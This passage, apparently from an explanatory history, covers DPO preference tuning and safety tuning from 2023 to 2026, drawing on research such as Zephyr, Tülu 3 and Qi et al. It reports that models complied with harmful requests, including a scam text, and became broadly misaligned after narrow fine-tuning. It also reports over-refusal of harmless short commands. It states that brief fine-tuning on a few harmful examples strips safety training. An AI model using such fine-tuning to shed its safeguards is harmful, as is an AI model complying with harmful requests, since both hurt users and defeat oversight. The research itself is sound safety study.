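For several months, few people used DPO to train well-known models. Lambert recalls a delay while the community worked out the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The rate that eventually worked for DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of what the same team used for supervised fine-tuning. The original claim that DPO needed almost no tuning apparently did not hold for general-purpose chat models.

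The data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts published in October 2023. Each prompt has answers from four models, and GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. Developers could now download preference data instead of hiring people to produce it.

The same month, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face applied direct preference optimization to UltraFeedback in *Zephyr*. They began with Mistral 7B, a new base model from the French company Mistral AI, and first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection generated by GPT-3.5. To make preference pairs from UltraFeedback, they took the answer with the highest average rating as the better one and picked one of the other three at random as the worse one. They reasoned that random picks would give more varied and more difficult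 pairs than always using the lowest-rated answer. Training took two to four hours on 16 data-centre GPUs, with β at 0.1, and involved no human annotators.

GPT-4 also graded Zephyr's answers. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2-Chat, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained with months of RLHF, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, Zephyr won 90.6 percent of the time and the same Llama 2-Chat model won 92.7 percent. Zephyr was much weaker than the closed models at mathematics and code.

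The team also trained versions with steps missing or changed, which shows how much of the result came from DPO:

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

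Without supervised fine-tuning first, the model had trouble even with the format of a conversation. More fine-tuning on the best answers lowered its scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the worse answers in the pairs seem to have been useful in training. One pass of DPO clearly improved the MT-Bench score, but the gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the grades. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output, and favours long answers even when they may be wrong. Zephyr's AlpacaEval answers were nearly twice as long as those of a comparable DPO model that another team trained a month later.

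### What the Zephyr team removed

UltraChat came from a model that OpenAI had trained to decline some requests and to qualify its answers. After a first round of fine-tuning, the Zephyr team noticed that their model opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They filtered such responses out of the training data.

On the model card for *zephyr-7b-beta*, the Hugging Face team describes this as removing the "in-built alignment" of the data sets. They write that it raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but warn that it also makes the model likely to produce problematic text when a user asks for it. The card doesn't give the size of the gain or separate the effect of deleting refusals from that of deleting pointless disclaimers.

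MT-Bench could not have shown a loss of safety. It covers subjects such as writing, mathematics and role play, and it rewards helpful answers, so a model is not penalized for never refusing. Tunstall and colleagues say that they focused on helpfulness and did not consider safety. In one of their examples, a user asks for a scam text message. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone wrote one, and so did the DPO version, which added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

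The model that made DPO popular was trained to be helpful, and its makers deliberately removed some of the restraint that Vicuna and similar models had accidentally picked up from ChatGPT. But they suggest that adding examples of hostile requests to the DPO data would probably make the model safer.

### Tülu 2 and the move to 70 billion parameters

In November 2023 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington tried the recipe on larger models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 examples from a mixture of sources, and then applied DPO. They write that they chose it "due to the simplicity of its implementation". They reused Zephyr's preference data, learning rate and three passes over the data, and were surprised that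 the same settings worked at every size, including 70 billion parameters, where nobody had shown stable DPO training before.

The recipe was easy to copy but still expensive to run at that size. Using it to train the largest model, Tülu 2+DPO 70B, took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips.

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rates of the three models by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points, and the largest became the second-best open model on that leaderboard. Scores for factual knowledge and code mostly changed little. But on a test of questions in several languages, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 13.5 points and the largest lost 17.8. The largest model's average over all the tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, even though its results on the chat leaderboards had clearly improved.

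Ivison and colleagues also measured how often models wrote toxic text when given prompts designed to elicit it. Zephyr did so 64 percent of the time. The smallest Tülu 2 model did so 7 percent of the time before DPO and 0.5 percent after. Both teams used the same loss, the same preference data and nearly the same settings, but they started from different base models and fine-tuned them on different conversations, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences caused the gap. Still, the gap shows that knowing a developer used DPO reveals very little about how the resulting model behaves.

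### A family of variants

Zephyr's team had trained the model with a ready-made DPO tool in TRL, Hugging Face's software library for post-training. Other researchers soon proposed changes to the loss. Each new version needed only a few lines of code, so libraries could add them quickly. By mid-2024, according to Interconnects, TRL's DPO tool offered seven loss functions, and more were coming.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight methods of this kind under equal conditions. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates and compared the best results. The table shows win rates for DPO and its best-known variants on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

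| Method | How it differs from DPO | Needs a reference model | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Yes | 19.0% |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, where DPO always favours a larger one | Yes | 19.1% |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs | Yes | Not tested |
| ORPO | Compares the odds of the two answers and combines SFT and preference training in one stage | No | 20.9% |
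| SimPO | Uses the average log-probability per word piece and demands a minimum margin | No | 21.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 2.6 percent, so all these methods helped a great deal. The margins of error are about two points either way, and the methods' ranking varied by model and test. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won more than 90 percent of comparisons and the eighth won 87 percent.

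For the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, results did depend consistently on whether a method compares the two answers in a pair or treats them separately. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO all use the difference between the two answers. The four other methods in the test push the better answer up and the worse one down separately, and they scored between 13.5 and 17.3 percent on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these methods waste training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. With a smaller Llama model, the two groups of methods were hard to tell apart.

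The table makes ORPO look better than it should. Its main attraction was that it needed no separate fine-tuning stage, but without one it won 14.8 percent of comparisons on a newer version of AlpacaEval. With one, it won 24.1 percent, about the same as DPO's 23.4. The fine-tuning stage can be small, though, since models trained on 5 to 10 percent of UltraChat's conversations reached at least 95 percent of the score they got from the full set.

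### DPO against PPO

Few people outside the large laboratories could run PPO well, so it was harder to settle whether DPO matched a well-run PPO. For *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the Tülu team built its own version of PPO and compared it with DPO on the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. The team gave both methods the same starting model and the same pairs from five data sets, and averaged the results over 11 tests. PPO scored higher on all five data sets, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at reasoning (1.3 points) and code (2.9) and worse at truthfulness (2.5). With UltraFeedback, the best of the data sets, PPO scored 62.2 and DPO 61.0. A much larger reward model raised PPO's score to 62.8. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where DPO scored 64.1 and the best PPO version 65.8.

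The choice of data made far more difference. The model's average score was 56.8 before preference training and ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 after the team ran DPO with 14 different preference data sets, so some of the data sets made it worse. The best ones improved instruction-following and truthfulness by more than 8 points each, but none changed its factual knowledge much.

Safety scores varied most. Training on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs raised the model's score from 91.8 to 93.1. Training instead on votes from the 2024 edition of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models, lowered it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. A developer who only wanted the opinions of real users could have undone much of the model's safety tuning by accident.

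PPO appears safer than DPO by 2.3 points on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from one data set, an earlier batch of Chatbot Arena votes. With that data set, PPO's safety score fell to 79.4 and DPO's to 67.3. The two methods were within a point of each other with each of the other four data sets.

One possible reason for PPO's small lead is that it trains on answers the model has just written, whereas DPO uses a fixed collection, often from other models. Another is that DPO's loss rewards only the gap between the two answers. The short note in the worked example became more likely, but both answers can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further. This happened with Zephyr, according to the training log on its model card, published by Hugging Face. By the end of training, the log-probability of the better answers in a held-out sample had fallen by about 45 on average,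 and that of the worse ones by about 83. The lost probability must go to text that appears in neither answer, which nobody has rated. Lambert writes that the practical impact of this is not well known.

### How much simplicity explains

DPO was as simple in June 2023 as it was in October, so something else must explain why it spread when it did. In October, a strong small base model, a large set of AI-labelled preferences and a learning rate that worked all became available. They spread together, and no record shows how much each contributed.

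The new data and the leaderboards could have helped PPO as much as DPO. That same autumn, a team released Xwin-LM, one of the few open models trained with PPO on AI-labelled preferences. Its 70-billion-parameter version won 95.6 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the largest Tülu 2 model. A developer who went by that leaderboard alone had reason to copy Xwin-LM, but the Tülu team copied Zephyr, citing DPO's simplicity. This is perhaps the best evidence that simplicity mattered, although it is only one team's account of its own choice.

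Library support is harder to treat as a separate cause. The TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) library offered PPO before DPO existed, so support alone did not make a method popular. A four-line loss is also easy for a library to add and maintain, so the support was partly a result of DPO's simplicity.

Personal connections may have mattered as much. Lambert helped build TRL, as he mentions in Interconnects, and co-wrote *Zephyr* and both Tülu papers. He is also the main source for how DPO caught on. Rogers would expect a new practice to spread through a small circle of people who know and trust one another, and a different method backed by the same people might also have caught on.

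SLiC-HF is close to a test of that idea. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google researchers, presented a method for training directly on preference pairs slightly before DPO appeared. Its loss raises the log-probability of the better answer until it exceeds that of the worse one by a set margin, and a second term keeps the model close to its fine-tuning data. The method doesn't need a reference model, so it uses even less memory than DPO, and the researchers described the engineering as almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Developers didn't use it, however, so the simplest method isn't always the one that spreads.

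Lambert says only that it "did not catch on due to a combination of factors". Some possible reasons appear in the paper. Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on summaries of Reddit posts, and only with T5, an older family of models with a different design from LLaMA. The direct version's summaries also kept getting longer as training went on. The team used a separate ranking model with 11 billion parameters to pick a good stopping point, but the summaries still averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before preference training. In the version they recommended, the model wrote several summaries and the ranking model chose among them, which brought back much of the work that a direct method was supposed to avoid. DPO's first tests included dialogue and used models built like the ones that hobbyists and universities were already fine-tuning. In Rogers's terms, DPO was more compatible with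 what its adopters had, and no more complex.

Companies that had the resources to run PPO also adopted DPO. Meta, which had used PPO for Llama 2-Chat, turned to DPO for Llama 3 Instruct, and Lambert also lists Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Memory is unlikely to have been the obstacle for either company. DPO is easy to debug and quick to rerun, which saves the time of expensive staff, and a large laboratory may value that as much as a small one values the hardware savings.

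Further simplification seems to have helped much less. ORPO and SimPO removed the reference model in 2024, yet Ivison and colleagues still called DPO the most popular method of its kind that June. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept a separate DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and a final reinforcement learning stage. Moving from PPO to DPO had removed two models from memory and the need to generate text during training. Removing the reference model as well saves 14 GB out of 126, and DPO can save the same amount if the reference model's log-probabilities are computed in advance.

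Developers also simplified how they made preference data. For UltraFeedback, four models answered each prompt and GPT-4 rated the answers. In 2025, according to Lambert, the teams behind two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently made preference pairs without a human or AI judge. They used an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as the better one in each pair and an answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion as the worse one, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than their source. The pairs therefore reflected whatever values the larger Qwen model had, as well as its skill.

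## 2023 to 2026: how much of the new tuning was safety tuning

A developer who already uses DPO needs only preference pairs about harmful requests to do safety tuning, and by the end of 2023 anyone could download tens of thousands of them. If easier methods spread safety tuning, we would expect small developers to have begun training on such data.

### What safety tuning costs

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports training times for models of 7 billion parameters on one 40 GB data-centre GPU. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and IBM trained the models with LoRA and QLoRA adapters. Much of their work used BeaverTails, a data set in which each prompt has two answers, with labels for which is better and whether each is safe. To teach harmlessness, they selected the prompts with one safe and one unsafe answer and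 marked the safe one as better. Supervised fine-tuning on BeaverTails took about 15 minutes and DPO about 60. With Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs, the times were 20 and 90 minutes.

An hour of DPO made the replies of a model that could already follow instructions clearly less toxic. The researchers gave each model the 1,000 most severe prompts from a public collection designed to draw out toxic text, and an automatic classifier gave higher scores to less toxic replies. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 1.27 before training, 1.98 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.52 after DPO. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly, from 53.5 to 52.9 percent.

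The same hour of DPO made the base version of Mistral 7B worse. Its toxicity score, on which higher is better, fell from 1.26 to −3.70 with QLoRA and to 0.64 with LoRA, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 1.86. The researchers therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning first and DPO second, the order the Zephyr team had used to train for helpfulness.

The choice of data also mattered. Many of the harmless answers in Anthropic's pairs decline to respond, whereas the safe answers in BeaverTails tend to explain more. Mistral 7B Instruct won 4.7 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 after DPO on Anthropic's harmless pairs, and 13.0 percent after DPO on the BeaverTails pairs. Combining helpful and harmless pairs from BeaverTails in one DPO run lowered the toxicity score to −0.03, worse than before any training. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on conflicting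 answers to similar prompts. Most small developers presumably want a model to be both helpful and harmless, so they could easily make this mistake.

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, used even fewer resources. He trained a 350-million-parameter model on Google Colab, a service that gives users a GPU through a web browser, using both the helpful and the harmless parts of Anthropic's data. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO raised the share of helpful answers from 22 to 66 percent. The share of harmless answers rose only from 42 to 44 percent, or one more answer out of 50, and DPO alone lowered it to 36 percent. With so few prompts, the changes in harmlessness are hard to distinguish from chance, but the gain in helpfulness is too large to be chance. Training on a well-known safety data set may therefore mainly make a model more helpful.

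### Which methods carry safety over to new requests

A larger experiment gives more reason for optimism. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* compares four preference methods on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that had already learned to follow instructions. The researchers trained it on 9,686 ordinary examples and 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. They tested the resulting models on harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and from two collections not used in training. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety judgments matched those of human annotators 98.4 percent of the time. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

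| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| SFT, then PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

The model in the first row had seen no safety examples, so the drop from 57.9 to 12.6 percent reflects the combined effect of DPO and the safety pairs. This isn't evidence that DPO is better than supervised fine-tuning on the same data. But the four preference methods shared their data, and DPO did about as well as PPO despite being far easier to run.

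Simplifying the method further seems to have made the model less safe. The model trained with ORPO, which drops the reference model, looked nearly as safe as the PPO one on requests like those in its training data but gave harmful answers to half of the DataAdvisor requests. DPO and ORPO had scored similarly on helpfulness tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the difference in safety. The comparison used one small model and one configuration per method, and better settings might narrow the gap.

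None of the five models refused more than 2.2 percent of harmless prompts. But those prompts were ordinary requests, and a model that answers them all may still refuse a question about something like how poisons work. The researchers also had to limit how much PPO changed the model, because false refusals rose steeply beyond a certain point.

### What the download records can show

By 2024, a single GPU and a free data set were enough to make a small model noticeably safer. It is harder to establish whether many people did this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest record of what people download. It analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

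Their figures on training methods cover far fewer models. Paid annotators read the documentation of the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. (Hugging Face's statement that 200 models account for this share seems to be a loose version of the same finding.) The shares below are weighted by downloads, and a model can have several labels.

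| Training method | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Instruction tuning | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Parameter-efficient tuning, such as LoRA | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Quantization (compressing the weights) | 0.0% | 12.2% |

Every method in the table grew, but it is unclear whether the RLHF row includes DPO, the most popular preference method of the period. The annotators' list included "Reinforcement learning from feedback" but not DPO, and they had no instructions on where to put it. One annotator might reasonably have counted a DPO model as RLHF, and another might have chosen instruction tuning or "Other", so the 4.1 percent could include DPO models or leave most of them out.

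For a derivative model, the annotators recorded only the step that produced it. A compressed copy of Llama 3 Instruct would count as quantization, even though its weights went through Meta's preference training. The RLHF share therefore understates how many downloaded models have had such training at some point. The undercount could be large, because three organisations that mainly convert models into convenient formats received over 22 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

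The share for parameter-efficient tuning has the opposite problem. Longpre and colleagues describe thousands of people making LoRA adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, mostly to give it new artistic styles. Only 20.3 percent of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. If all the models labelled RLHF were text generators, they would account for about a fifth of text-generator downloads.

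These labels don't record what the training was for. The training data would be the best clue, but fewer developers now publish it. The share of downloads going to models with public training data fell from 79.3 percent in the period up to 2022 to 39.8 percent in 2025. The growth in the table is therefore evidence that post-training spread, but it would look the same if none of the new training had concerned safety.

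### What people write about their derivatives

Developers can explain a model's purpose on its model card, the descriptive page in its repository. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the cards and tags of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the parent models named there to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves like those in Rogers's theory, but the curves don't distinguish compressed copies from safety-tuned models.

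About two-thirds of all models have a card. A derivative's card is on average half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter, and about 30 percent of derivatives have a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merged or compressed models, and infer that training software writes them. If so, the tools that simplified tuning also made it easy to publish a model without describing it. A missing explanation doesn't show that a developer skipped safety tuning, but outsiders would have to test the model to find out, as one audit of public fine-tunes later did.

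Licence changes partly show whether people keep a maker's restrictions when doing so only requires copying some text. The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives, usually to a more permissive one. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms. When it changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. Laufer and colleagues think a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Some uploaders may also have accepted a default without reading either licence. In both cases, the maker's restrictions disappeared from the label, but the model's behaviour did not necessarily change.

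### Safety data sets and their users

The most direct test would be to count the models trained on known safety data sets and compare that number with the count for general preference data sets such as UltraFeedback. Uploaders on Hugging Face can tag a model with the data they used, but Laufer and colleagues found that the most common such tag is "imagefolder", a generic name for a folder of pictures. Longpre and colleagues' annotators recorded whether a model's data were public, but not what the data contained. Neither study compares safety data with general preference data.

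A shortage of safety data probably doesn't explain the low uptake of safety tuning. The Mila and IBM researchers obtained 46,625 harmlessness pairs from BeaverTails and 42,507 from Anthropic's collection, which together exceed the number of pairs used in Zephyr's preference training.

The documented uses of safety datasets come from research. Besides BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the WildGuardMix dataset appears in the training data of both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Researchers have to report what they trained on, but a company that adds safety data to a private customer-service model leaves no public record. Counting uses in published papers therefore overstates research laboratories' share of users.

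### Tülu 3, an open recipe that includes safety

The most detailed account of safety tuning by anyone other than a model's maker comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, they published the weights, data and code for every later stage. Their mixture for supervised fine-tuning has 939,344 prompts:

| Subject | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
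| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Code | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and other requests to decline | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Many languages | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% |

The safety share consists of 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 10,983 from CoCoNot. The first two contain plain and disguised requests, some harmful and some innocent. CoCoNot covers requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with, such as unanswerable questions, and adds similar ones that it should answer. The team had GPT-4o write new answers for WildGuardMix because the originals came from a weaker model. As with Vicuna, another open model therefore picked up OpenAI's view of what to refuse, although this time the developers wanted the refusals.

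To measure the effect of the safety data, the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without it. The model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average of its 11 other scores went from 57.1 to 56.5, so the safety data had not made the model worse overall on those other measures. This is good evidence that safety training need not weaken a model. Training on the safety data also took little compute. The whole run used 32 GPUs for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours, and the safety examples took about 23 of those if they were of average length.

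The score of 93.1 is probably somewhat inflated. The team held back unseen tests for every other skill to check whether it had tuned its recipe too closely to the development tests, but it had none for safety. It did remove training examples that overlapped with the safety tests.

Later training stages reversed some of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.2 on safety after DPO and 85.5 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 94.4 to 89.0 after DPO, then to 88.3 after reinforcement learning. About 15 percent of the prompts available for DPO concerned safety, so the decline did not come from leaving the subject out. The team kept these stages because they raised the overall averages, especially for chat.

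Lambert and colleagues also ran the same tests on other developers' models. AlpacaEval 2, in the table, is a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

| Model | Tuned by | Starting point | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Meta | Base model | 33.4 | 76.5 |
| Nemotron 70B | Nvidia | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Hermes 3 70B | Nous Research | Base model | 28.4 | 57.9 |
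| Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | Ai2 | Base model | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | Ai2 | Base model | 49.8 | 88.3 |

Smaller models show an even wider spread. Magpie 8B scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than every other model of its size, but 46.4 on safety. Two other open supervised fine-tuning recipes, RLHFlow and MAmmoTH2, scored 43.5 and 47.8 on safety. All three did far worse than the Tülu 3 model trained without safety data. Some low scores reflect formatting errors or repetition rather than harmful answers, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Still, these developers had the same base models and simple methods as Ai2, and only Ai2's models scored above 85.

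### From Olmo 3 to Olmicro

A year after Tülu 3, the institute released Olmo 3, for which it had also trained the base model. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), post-training again consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's rate was 39.0 percent. Supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version lowered it to 3.0 percent, DPO raised it again, and the final model's rate was 3.9 percent. On AILuminate, the corresponding rates for the base, fine-tuned and final models were 35.4, 4.8 and 9.8 percent.

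Different researchers using different tests found the same pattern in Tülu 3. In both recipes, supervised fine-tuning, the oldest and simplest method, produced most of the safety gain. DPO made both models slightly less safe, although it had made LLaMA much safer in the comparison of preference methods. The most likely explanation is that LLaMA had seen no safety data and had much room to improve, whereas these two models already refused nearly everything they should before DPO, and their DPO pairs were chosen largely for other skills.

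The family's latest release leaves safety tuning to others. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for researchers to study on modest hardware. The post-training it demonstrates improves mathematical reasoning. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent, released the next day, that learned in simulated search environments. Leaving safeguards out of Olmicro is reasonable, because these researchers need base models without them. But anyone who turns Olmicro into a chatbot will have to add the safety data from Ai2's earlier recipes themselves.

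### Explaining the shortfall

Many derivatives are not chatbots and don't need this kind of safety tuning. The question is why so many developers of general chat models skipped it or did much less of it than Ai2.

The cost of training can't explain much of this for small models, because training one takes a single GPU an hour. Skilled people needed longer to assemble the data and test the results, but Ai2 has offered both its data and its testing software for free since November 2024.

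Incentives are a better explanation. Safety tuning is what Rogers calls a preventive innovation, so a developer sees little return from it. The evidence is indirect, because few developers write down why they left something out. The Zephyr team did comment, but said only that it had concentrated on helpfulness.

Leaderboards reinforce this. Nvidia's further training of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct doubled its AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered its safety score by 7.5 points. When the Tülu team removed 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4 from its training mixture, the safety score rose by 2.1 points and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5. A developer who looks only at the chat score will choose Nvidia's further training and keep the conversations, and both choices lower the safety score. Still, the final Tülu 3 model beat Meta's on both chat and safety, so a developer can rank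 high without giving up safety. Hermes 3 scored below Meta's model on both, which the pursuit of rankings can't explain.

Some developers may assume that the model's maker has already done the safety tuning. This is reasonable if they start from an instruct model, and Nemotron did keep most of Llama's safety score, but the maker's tuning has to survive any later training. The assumption is wrong for anyone who starts from a base model, as Hermes 3 and Magpie did.

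Fear of over-refusal has the firmest technical basis. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, explains that harmful prompts in safety data are often short commands beginning with "Write" or "Explain", while harmless examples elsewhere in the mixture tend to be longer. A model trained on both can learn to refuse short commands in general, including the tenant's request for a note about a dripping tap. The researchers had another model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same wording and length, then trained on helpful answers to those as well. Tülu 3 used CoCoNot's harmless look-alikes for the same purpose, and its developers report that these helped prevent needless refusals. DPO and LoRA made the training itself easy, but somebody still has to write or generate the look-alikes and check that the model answers them.

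## 2023 to 2026: fine-tuning that changes a model's values, by accident and on purpose

A developer who tunes an instruct model without adding safety data relies on the maker's safety tuning to survive the new training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that the safety tuning may not survive, even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

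### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the models' answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

Qi and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning it takes to deliberately remove a model's safety training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it willing to follow nearly any harmful instruction. Llama 2-Chat, which had been through months of RLHF at Meta, lost most of its safety tuning after training on 100 harmful examples or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, including the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, also made both models give more harmful answers, though the effect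 was weaker.

Accidental damage is harder to notice. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and trusts the maker's safety work. That person will check whether the model teaches well, but has no particular reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests unrelated to school.

They suggest that the model may forget its earlier training as it learns new material, or that practice in being helpful may weaken its habit of refusing. Datasets like Alpaca consist almost entirely of answers that do what the prompt asks.

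Others soon found similar effects with narrower data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this work, reports that training on grade-school math problems also weakened Llama 2-Chat's refusals, and that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tended to do the most damage. In a partly accidental case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming.

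### How large the effect is

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, also ran their own experiment to find out how reliable a single test of this kind is. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, leaving out anything related to safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the model on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

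In every case, the models fulfilled a substantially larger share of harmful requests, but the random seed made a large difference. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of them with one seed and 82 percent with another. A researcher who trained two models once each could easily mistake a gap of that size for evidence that one recipe is safer.

The team then had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and trained it on those answers. This did far less damage, and one pass over its own Dolly answers made the model slightly safer. The harm therefore seems to come from the new content, not from fine-tuning itself.

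The size of the rise is hard to interpret because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they started from base models, some of the increase may reflect the models learning to answer requests at all, since a base model that merely continues the text of a harmful prompt has not fulfilled the request.

A larger experiment from the same institution gave less alarming results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four instruct models on tasks with checkable answers. They reasoned that developers keep whichever version does the task best, so researchers should measure the safety of that version. They sent each model 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to flag harmful replies.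 The table shows the percentage of replies flagged before and after training on each task.

| Model | Before | Maths problems | Science with reasoning | Science, one-letter answers | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

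The percentage rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but by less than three points in eight of those. It fell in the other five, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became much safer on three of the four tasks.

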